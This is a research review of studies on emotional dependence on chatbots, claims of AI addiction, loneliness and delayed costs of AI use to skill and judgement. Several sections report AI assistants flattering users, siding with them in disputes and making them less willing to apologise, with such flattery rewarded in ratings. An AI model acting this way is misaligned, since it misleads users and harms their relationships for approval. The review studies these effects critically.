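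In a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given weeks later, then let people use each for a month or more.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab is more informative about voluntary use, because participants could use the assistant as much as they liked beyond a daily minimum. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports its main results. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants received a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic.

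On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial and socialised less with others. No group went without the chatbot, so both changes might have happened without it.

The comparisons between assigned groups gave little evidence that a more human-like assistant is worse for people. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those assigned either voice reported less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than those assigned text. People assigned personal topics were lonelier than those with no set topic, but less dependent. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that emotional conversations increased reliance. The studies may disagree because their comparison groups differed. People with no set topic could still talk to ChatGPT about their feelings, whereas Kirk's comparison group debated policy.

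Comparing people with equal usage can also hide an effect. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them dependent, an analysis that holds time constant misses this part of the voice's effect. This may matter, because the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic.

The heaviest users socialised less by the end and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. But they chose to use ChatGPT heavily, so we can't tell whether the heavy use or the problems came first. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may see fewer friends that month and talk to ChatGPT every night, and adjusting for how lonely he was at the start won't account for the breakup. Researchers would have to assign people's hours of use to find out whether the extra hours do harm.

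Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day, although they had free access to it. This is evidence that the average person does not develop a strong urge to use it, at least within a month. The evidence is not conclusive, because some participants may also have chatted on their own accounts.

Phang and colleagues also used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotional content in more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They focused on about 6,000 of the heaviest users of its voice mode. Even in this group, most people showed most of these signs in less than 1% of their conversations, while a few showed them in more than half. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of both heavy and ordinary users considered ChatGPT a friend. Dependence may also be concentrated in a small group, in which case trial averages would largely hide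 it.

### Loneliness and time with other people

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested flattery more directly. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. The three versions had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. People with the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, but they did not spend less time with others.

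Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The explanation is reasonable, although the effect on social satisfaction was small and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory.

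In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. This supports the idea that immediate preferences favour flattery, but a short trial can't show whether participants would have made the same choice a month later.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results contradict Kirk's on one point. Participants in Ibrahim's study felt more understood by the AI as the weeks went by, with the steepest rise for the sycophantic version, while in Kirk's study this feeling declined. The studies used different questions, and Kirk's combined understanding with feelings of connection. Half of Kirk's participants were also debating policy, and all of them had to talk to the model every weekday, which may have become tiresome. Until someone runs both designs with the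 same questions, it is unclear whether people usually feel more or less understood by an AI over time.

Studies that follow people's ordinary use over a year find more signs of harm, but provide weaker evidence about its cause. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who had increased their social use felt more isolated later on. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. The evidence of harm rests on a single question about isolation, so Folk and Dunn seem right to call their analysis exploratory.

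*Living with AI Companions*, which surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart, linked heavier use to less time with other people in person. Sycophancy did not reduce that time in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, but three weeks may be too short to change someone's social life. The Character.AI study measured both chatbot use and time with people in its second survey, so some users may have lost touch with friends before turning to the app. The link between chatbot engagement and lower wellbeing through reduced contact was also tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of engagement.

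The results also depend on what people would otherwise have done, as the blog post *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* argues. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness. Yet 404 Media reports that when Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a human stranger as a texting partner for new college students, only the stranger significantly reduced loneliness. Talking to a chatbot may be better than spending the evening alone but worse than spending it with almost anyone else. If so, chatbots will do the most harm to people who would otherwise have gone out, who may not be the loneliest people.

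### Does use grow?

If talking to chatbots builds up a habit stock, people should use them more over time until the habit levels off. Folk and Dunn found no such growth on average across four surveys. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that between 26% and 30% of participants had used chatbots for social purposes at each survey, and that the average frequency did not change significantly. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI. The odds of continuing about doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity of use, but using the app mainly for companionship made no difference.

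Phang and colleagues tracked their heavy voice users for up to three months. Signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, but a few people showed a clear increase. The researchers didn't know what was happening in these people's lives, so they couldn't say whether ChatGPT had caused the increase.

These results make it unlikely that most people who try chatbots for company steadily increase their use, but they are less informative about whether a minority does. Many participants were already users when the studies began, so their use may have grown earlier. People in serious difficulty are also less likely to answer a survey a year later, and in *Living with AI Companions* only 37% of the original participants did. Average use would also stay the same if five people in a hundred went from one hour a day to three while ten others cut their use by an hour a day.

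## Does heavy use meet the criteria for addiction?

Using an AI assistant for hours every day is not enough to meet the criteria for any recognised addiction. The closest condition is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization includes in ICD-11, its current classification of diseases. Gaming disorder has three core features: impaired control over gaming, growing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally has to last twelve months. If we apply these criteria to chatbot use, a programmer who works with an assistant for nine hours a day may have none of the three features. A student who uses one for two hours a night could have them all if he keeps failing to cut down, no longer sees his friends and is about to fail his degree.

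The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, describes Internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs further study. A person must meet at least five of its nine criteria within a year, and loss of control is only one of them. A gamer could meet five through preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, lying about how much she plays and playing to escape her problems, without ever having tried to stop. A questionnaire based on the DSM-5 list may therefore include people who don't meet the ICD-11 criteria.

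Neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 lists a disorder of AI use, as Vasiliu notes in a May 2026 review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, published in June, treats AI addiction as real but acknowledges that DSM-5 does not include it. The omission is only weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist, because manuals change slowly and some people couldn't control their gaming before ICD-11 listed gaming disorder.

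Vasiliu suggests provisional criteria for problematic chatbot use: loss of control, impaired functioning, continued use despite known harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The first three are close to those for gaming disorder. The fourth is much less specific to disorder, since many healthy people cope with a bad day by phoning a friend or going for a run.

### What the questionnaires measure

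Most estimates of AI addiction come from questionnaires, of which Vasiliu found at least seven. Researchers adapted several from older scales for smartphones or social media, including one for addiction to WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Vasiliu warns that this can become circular. If researchers replace "smartphone" with "AI" in a list of addiction symptoms, high scores show that people agree with the statements, but not that the statements identify an addiction to AI.

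Many of the questions also have innocent answers. The examples below come from a scale that Vasiliu describes and from a checklist that Gong and Li (2026) used in *The adaptive ecological trap*, an interview study of Chinese teenagers:

| What the question is about | A harmless reason to say yes |
|---|---|
| Going to AI first with a difficult problem | It usually explains the problem faster than a textbook |
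| Feeling anxious or uncomfortable if unable to use a chatbot | An essay is due tomorrow |
| Feeling upset, restless or bored after a day without AI | The person enjoys using it |
| Lying to parents or teachers about AI use | The school forbids it |

Gong and Li's checklist has six yes-or-no questions, and four yeses indicate a "dependency tendency". Suppose a girl asks AI first when she is stuck on her homework, uses it almost every day and feels uncomfortable if she misses a day, gets bored without it, and hides her use from a teacher who has banned it. She meets the threshold, but she can answer no to the questions about harm and difficulty stopping, because her grades are fine and she has never tried to stop. Those two questions are much closer to the criteria for addiction than the other four. Gong and Li interviewed only students whose teachers had already noticed at least two warning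 signs, so their participants probably had more serious problems than hers. A survey that used the checklist alone could count students like her as having a dependency tendency.

Going to AI first is also becoming a normal way to work. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), 119 software engineers described their use of language models. Many turned to a model before looking at documentation or asking a colleague, but still checked its output. Most of the dependence they described was functional, meaning the tool had become part of how they did their jobs. Reports that resembled addiction were less common and mainly involved emotional attachment or difficulty moderating use. The researchers distinguish this difficulty from impaired control, but it sounds like a mild form of the same problem. Because they set out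 to describe engineers' experiences, the study doesn't show how common the problem is.

A longer questionnaire can still count reliance as addiction. Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, developed an 18-item scale with four parts, one measuring strong reliance on AI for tasks at the expense of one's own effort. Among the 803 Turkish undergraduates who took it, daily users scored higher than less frequent users on all four parts. This could mean that addicted students use AI daily, or that students who use AI daily for coursework agree with more statements about relying on it. Agreeing that life without AI tools would feel "unbearable", an item that passed expert review, is harder to explain as ordinary reliance.

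These problems make high estimates of prevalence hard to believe. Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 32.7% showed addictive patterns of use. The survey's threshold was probably too low, since that rate would make chatbots about as addictive for these students as Robinson and Berridge estimate heroin is for people who try it. However, students also reported failed attempts to cut down, which deserve to be taken seriously.

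In a survey of Chinese adolescents, also cited by Vasiliu, the rate of AI dependence rose from 17% to 24% within a semester. The second wave had about 1,200 fewer participants, so some of the rise could reflect who dropped out. More students may also have started using AI for schoolwork.

Vasiliu also reports that, among 223 people, those with higher ChatGPT addiction scores were less likely to intend to keep using ChatGPT. Perhaps they wanted to stop because they had lost control of their use, which would support the scale. Or perhaps they were just dissatisfied with ChatGPT and about to quit. Researchers could find out by checking a few months later whether these people had managed to stop.

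### The case against AI addiction

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025), the best-known objection to the idea of chatbot addiction, argues that researchers should not call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that studies of chatbot use had not provided that evidence. New technologies have often caused moral panics, and a mistaken diagnosis could lead to unnecessary treatment or excessive regulation of a useful tool. In *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Loscalzo mentions research on chatbot dependence alongside papers on milk tea addiction and problematic watching of videos of people eating large meals. Citing Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues, Loscalzo warns that treating so many common activities as disorders could damage the credibility of research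 on behavioural addiction.

The comparison with milk tea is a little unfair, because chatbots can respond to a person's loneliness at any hour. But the objection about evidence was right in 2025, and later reviews mostly support it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all were surveys, most measured people only once, and more than half recruited university students. Researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" inconsistently, and often defined one thing and measured another. One study set out to investigate reliance but defined it as an emotional bond.

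Dagnino and colleagues found that the results made more sense when they sorted the studies by what each had measured. Compulsive use was associated with depression, loneliness and low self-esteem. Relying on AI for thinking was associated with academic stress and trust in AI, and there was some evidence that it eroded skills. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness and anxious attachment. If these are separate problems with separate causes, combining them into one addiction score will hide which of them a person has.

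Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical studies and rated the evidence from 16 as lower in value and from the other six as moderate. Yan worked alone and did not keep complete search records, so another reviewer might have chosen or rated the studies differently. But Yan's assessment agrees with that of Dagnino and colleagues, who searched more systematically.

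Some psychiatrists and psychologists still think the addiction framework is useful. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a potential behavioural addiction that can interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. They refer to early clinical observations of people whose mental health deteriorated. But such cases can be very serious without being addiction. For example, someone could come to believe in a plot against him after three conversations with a chatbot he could easily have stopped using.

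Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a better reply in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They argue that demanding strong evidence before using the word "addiction" could leave people with real problems undiagnosed, and they also looked for the evidence that the critics had found missing.

### People who say they are addicted

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app. This person had lost interest in old hobbies, felt chest pain when doing anything except chatting with the AI, and found that only chatting relieved the stress. Another spent whole days on stories with chatbot characters while their schoolwork suffered. Two people trying to quit dreamed about relapsing.

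The first account includes loss of control, use that took priority over other activities, and distress. If it is accurate and the pattern lasted long enough, it would be hard to call this just heavy use. A clinician would still need to ask about depression, because losing interest in other activities is also one of its main symptoms.

Accounts this severe were a minority even in this sample. Only 197 of the 334 entries described any symptoms. Preoccupation with the chatbot was the most common, appearing in 109 entries. Conflict with other parts of life appeared in 63, relapse or failure to cut down in 45, and withdrawal in 38. So about one in seven of the people who called their use addictive described relapsing or failing to cut down. More of them may have done so without mentioning it in their Reddit posts.

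The study shows that some people have serious trouble controlling their chatbot use, but it can't show how common such people are, because the researchers selected for them. They searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", then kept only entries whose writers said they had the problem themselves.

Shen and colleagues sorted the cases they could classify into three types. In 125, people were absorbed in role-play with fictional characters. In 86, they had formed a bond with a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Only 13 were about the endless pursuit of questions and information. Nine of those 13 mentioned symptoms, but none described relapse. The choice of forums must have affected these proportions, but the posts still contain much more evidence of addiction to fiction and companionship than to the kind of help most people want from an assistant.

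The researchers trace all three types to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a news article from the University of British Columbia, suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame. But design includes more than training for approval. Agreeableness, which such training would most obviously increase, was a theme in 13 entries, compared with 86 for companionship and 22 for customisation. A company could let users create a perfect boyfriend without training a model on their ratings. However, the count may understate the role of agreeableness, because users may not notice it or may describe it as being understood.

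### Withdrawal, grief or annoyance?

Withdrawal is difficult to study when people can open a chatbot whenever they like, but companies sometimes change a chatbot for everyone at once. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied two such changes, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*, an article for the Harvard Gazette. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. The other change was OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to the colder GPT-5 in August 2025. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change:

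| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Replika's change drew a larger reaction, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships, but Replika also gave its users less warning.

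These are shares of posts, so they don't show how many users were upset. If a forum normally gets 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative, and an update prompts 40 extra complaints, the negative share rises to 38% without any change in the other posts. De Freitas also points out that Reddit users are probably heavier users than average, and that words such as "depressed" are not a clinical assessment.

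The Psychiatric Times commentary interprets anger at the new ChatGPT as withdrawal, and Vasiliu describes the reactions to Replika's change as withdrawal-like. Grief seems a better description of much of what users wrote. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* distinguishes practical dependence on an assistant from reliance on a familiar partner. An equally capable replacement should satisfy someone who has lost a practical tool, but someone who has lost a partner may still grieve.

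ChatGPT users still had a capable chatbot after the update, so losing access can't explain their reaction. They could still have been in withdrawal, just as a smoker can be after switching to cigarettes without nicotine. If they were in withdrawal from warmth and praise, another equally warm chatbot should have relieved it quickly, whereas it would have been little comfort if they were grieving for a particular character. If they were annoyed, they should have been unhappy mainly when the new model did something worse. Following the same people for several months, including some who switched to another chatbot, could help separate these explanations.

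Grief for a chatbot isn't evidence of addiction, because people also grieve for friends and dogs. The grief can still be intense, and a company that causes it should take it seriously. De Freitas says attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but he sees a risk that users become vulnerable to whatever the company does next.

### How many people are affected?

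Estimates based on what people write to ChatGPT are far lower than those from questionnaires. Briefly's *The Emotional Implications of the AI Risk Report 2026* reports that researchers from OpenAI and MIT found signs of increasing emotional dependency in about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people a week. Briefly is a news aggregator, so this is second-hand. The two numbers are consistent only if ChatGPT had about 327 million weekly users. It had 1.2 billion by October 2026, and the same rate would then mean 1.8 million people.

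Even if the 0.15% figure is correct, it is a rate of emotional dependence, not of addiction. It could be too high, because rare conditions are easy to overcount. Suppose 0.05% of users are dependent, and software finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would report a rate of about 0.15%, and two thirds of the people it flagged would not be dependent. The figure could also be too low, because someone who spends six hours a day on role-play may never write anything that sounds like dependence. It also doesn't cover companion apps, where attachment is probably more common.

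The student surveys gave rates more than a hundred times higher, but they measured something different, in groups that use AI heavily for schoolwork. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as becoming dependent, but they didn't measure loss of control, so their figure is no better as a guide to addiction. To get a useful estimate, researchers would have to interview a random sample of users about failed attempts to stop and the harm that followed, then interview them again a year later. The true rate of addiction is probably well below the questionnaire figures, but we don't yet have the evidence to tell whether it is 0.01% or 1%.

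### Loneliness and distress as an alternative explanation

Many heavy users may be turning to chatbots to cope with a problem they already had. In the survey of Chinese adolescents that found dependence rising from 17% to 24%, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Vasiliu reports that using AI to escape bad feelings and using it for company both helped explain the link, while using it for fun or to complete tasks did not. The result suggests that distress often comes first, though a semester may be too short for dependence to make someone depressed.

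Vasiliu also describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on a celebrity he admired. He talked to them for about two hours a day, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two characters who behaved like caring sisters, and ruled out romance. He improved over the next ten days. One case can't show that the new characters caused the improvement. But he improved while still using the chatbot, which suggests that the romantic role-play had been a bigger problem than the chatbot. His ability to keep to the new rules also counts against a severe loss of control.

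Gong and Li's interviews suggest how coping might turn into dependence. In their account, teenagers turn to AI because they lack something, such as help with schoolwork or someone to talk to. The AI helps, but they get less practice at solving problems or dealing with people, so they need it more. This is plausible, but all 38 teenagers were selected because they seemed dependent. The study would have missed any who used AI to get through a bad term and then stopped. Gong and Li also cite a meta-analysis in which chatbots modestly reduced depression and anxiety in young people.

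We can't tell from the amount of use who is coping well. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use a chatbot equally often may do so for casual enjoyment, for extra reassurance, or because it has become central to how they manage their emotions. A widower who chats for an hour every evening, for example, might otherwise have watched television alone.

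People can also become addicted to something they use to cope. Many people start drinking heavily because they are anxious, and some of them become addicted to alcohol. Several of the Reddit users had struggled with excessive daydreaming before they found chatbots, and one said that a role-play app had made it far more intense. Their earlier problem may explain why they were vulnerable, but it doesn't show that the chatbots were harmless.

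Researchers could separate the two explanations by helping a random half of a group of lonely, heavy users find company, for example through a weekly club. If people use chatbots mainly to make up for missing company, those who make friends should use them less without trying. If they still want to cut down and can't, something other than loneliness is sustaining the habit, even if loneliness started it.

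## The delayed costs to users

People who aren't addicted to an assistant can still lose things like company, skill or good judgement by using it. But training on immediate approval will miss a cost only if it comes later than the benefit and the user can't notice it, or won't count it, when she rates the reply. A slow reply wastes the user's time, but she is already annoyed when she rates it. Someone who asks for a recipe for a very rich cake will gain weight later, but she knows that and can mark the recipe down if she minds.

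### Company

The best evidence that assistants leave people with less company comes from an experiment in which users gave them up. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Few participants used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

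The table shows how the two-week group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Emotional state | No clear difference |

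A difference of 0.10 is small, meaning that a random member of the two-week group would be less lonely than a random member of the one-day group only about 53% of the time. The difference in how many people participants talked to each day widened over the two weeks. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, but only 8% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for something an AI would normally have provided.

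Participants could earn $80 for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day, which complicates the result. The two-week group might have spent the extra money on going out. They also had more reason to stay in the study, and 76% of them answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. If those who dropped out of the one-day group had busier social lives, those who remained would be lonelier on average. However, a rough calculation suggests that dropout could explain the whole 0.16 difference only if the extra dropouts were more than one standard deviation less lonely than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, although dropout could explain part of it.

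Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have reported the benefits they expected from a break. But people who were just giving positive answers should have reported a better mood too, and the study found no effect on mood or broader wellbeing, which agrees with Kirk and colleagues' null result. About one in five of those who finished the two weeks broke the rule at some point, which probably made the measured effects smaller. An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, but the results are not favorable to OpenAI's product.

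Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the effect did not vary with their usual daily hours of use. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes more embedded in a person's routines over time, which would fit a cost that builds slowly. But people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ in other ways, such as working alone more often. The lack of any link with daily hours also counts against the simplest theory, that every hour with an assistant replaces some time with people.

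The follow-up also tested for habit, much as Allcott and colleagues did with social media. After the payments ended, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. The ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. These records are weak evidence against a habit, because the margin of error for time spent is nearly eight times the size of the estimate. But participants may also have wrongly believed that they had cut down. If their use did return to normal, something else must have kept their loneliness down, perhaps friendships they had revived during the two weeks.

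The experiment doesn't show that training for approval is to blame. Someone who used to ask a colleague about spreadsheet formulas will stop asking once any program explains them well, even if it does so bluntly. Cookbooks and search engines have probably had a similar effect. Flattery might still add to the loss, although it did not reduce social time in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26) and expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18).

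A user rating a reply could hardly notice this loss of company, whatever its cause. A woman who asks ChatGPT for a lasagne recipe sees a good recipe and doesn't think about the phone call she would otherwise have made to her sister. Even after two weeks without AI, 42% of the written answers described little or no change in the participants' social lives.

### Skill

There is more evidence about skill, but it is mixed. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that offered hints, or no AI while they practised maths. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it for the last three. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*,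 Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn unfamiliar programming tools with or without AI.

Two other studies looked at longer periods. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study a topic such as gene editing, and tested them again a week later. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 Chinese students, most of whom started using AI during that time. The table compares people who used or had access to AI with those who didn't:

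| Study | While using AI | Later, without AI | When the unaided test came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Practice grades 48% higher | Exam grades 17% lower | Same session |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | More problems solved | 71% of problems solved, against 77% | Immediately |
| Shen and Tamkin | Two minutes faster (not significant) | Quiz score of 50%, against 67% | Minutes later |
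| Contractor and Reyes | Essays slightly better (not significant) | Test scores 5.1 percentage points higher | A week later |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Homework scores 18% higher, in 30% less time | Monthly exam scores 20% lower | Within six months |

In most of these studies, the AI users missed some practice, which isn't the same as losing a skill they already had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the short trials alone do not establish lasting skill loss. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some may have stopped trying once the assistant was gone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people did much better at a board game with AI help, then played about as well as everyone else without it, with no lasting gain or loss.

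Failing to learn something can still have lasting consequences. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In the Chinese study, the loss in entrance exam scores took about two years to reach its full size of 18% for college entrance and 24% for high school entrance. If that is right, an hour-long experiment would miss most of the loss.

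However, the Chinese students chose when to start using AI. Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in their scores with those of students who never used it, but losing interest in school could lead a student both to start copying homework from AI and to do worse in exams. The estimated losses are also surprisingly large, at about 1.4 standard deviations of students' average monthly scores. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers adapted.

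*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) helps with the problem of self-selection. It examined millions of answers on a maths learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results then fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. A general loss of interest in maths would not explain the better unsupervised results, though it would explain the worse supervised ones.

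#### Answers and hints

The losses seem to depend largely on whether people ask AI for answers or explanations. In the Chinese study, about 81% of AI users finished their homework much faster than even the fastest non-users, and the losses were concentrated in that group. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Among the programmers, the 12 who relied on AI to write or fix their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz, and the 12 who used it to understand the code averaged at least 65%.

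People chose these ways of working, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the hint-giving version. It raised practice grades by 127%, more than the ordinary chatbot did, and prevented most of the loss in the exam. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes' experiment learned more with an ordinary chatbot, but they had little reason to rush because they had to stay in the room. Contractor and Reyes point out that many students use AI to save time, and that how they spend that time affects how much they learn overall.

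#### Can people tell that they are learning less?

Users sometimes can't tell that AI has reduced their learning. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. But the programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who had it, so some of the programmers probably noticed the cost. The undergraduates who had used AI estimated that it had raised their scores by 3.8 points, close to the true effect, whereas those who hadn't used it expected a gain of 25 points. Experience may make people better judges of the cost, but users give a thumbs-up within seconds of seeing a response.

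Users may fail to avoid the harm even when they notice it. In a three-month trial with chess clubs, described by Knowledge at Wharton, the training software gave every student tips at moments it selected, and some students could also ask for help at any time. Those who could ask improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. INSEAD Knowledge reports that they knew they were relying on the AI too much, yet used it more and more. Of the findings on skill, this one most resembles a problem of self-control. It falls short of addiction because the students may not have tried to stop, and the main harm was to their chess.

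None of these studies varied how the developer had trained the model. Training on approval could make the problem worse if students prefer answers to hints, which seems likely when a deadline is close. But an assistant that helps people learn could still be popular. The Turkish students who got hints thought they had done better in the exam than they had, so they might have rated the tutor highly.

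### Judgement

Flattering advice can change how people see a quarrel before they rate the advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version were afterwards one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

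Because the other version was disapproving, we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery. If a man initially rates how right he was at 5, a one-point difference could mean that approval raised his rating to 5.5 and disapproval lowered it to 4.5, or that approval did nothing and disapproval lowered it to 4. The conflicts were also ambiguous, so some people may have had nothing to apologise for.

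Cheng and colleagues' other experiment is less open to that last objection. In it, 804 people imagined themselves as the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Those who read a reply taking their side rated themselves about two points more in the right than those who read a reply agreeing with the Reddit readers, and were about a point and a half less willing to make amends. But the disputes were imagined, and it is easier to decide not to apologise in an imagined dispute than in a real one.

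Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one and found less evidence of harm. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Three weeks of such conversations did not make people less intellectually humble either. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, so both sets of results could be right. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that flattery, compared with an even-handed reply, may do less harm than Cheng and colleagues' figures imply.

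It is also unclear how often assistants side with people who are in the wrong. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault, and asked for a one-word verdict. The models cleared the writer 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would have. To show that the models favour whoever is asking, we would also need to know how often they cleared people whom the readers had cleared.

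If flattery does discourage apologies, the cost comes later, perhaps when a friend stops calling. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone went on to apologise. Ratings might not reflect this cost, because participants described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, and so had little reason to rate it lower.

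### Costs people accept and costs they regret

The benefits of using AI can outweigh a harm that is real, delayed and hard to notice. Shen and Tamkin cite workplace studies in which AI helped call centre staff resolve 15% more problems and consultants complete 12% more tasks, with less experienced workers usually gaining most. In its summary of their experiment, Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do but hinder them in learning new skills. The undergraduates with AI learned more and enjoyed studying more. People who gave up AI for two weeks worked about the same hours as before, but they may have got less done.

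An accountant who has ChatGPT draft her letters may slowly get worse at writing them and not mind, because she never liked it and no client has complained. A trainee who has it check every contract may regret it in five years, when she has to catch its mistakes and never learned how. Both would probably have given the replies a thumbs-up, but only the accountant would make the same choice again if she knew how it would affect her skills.

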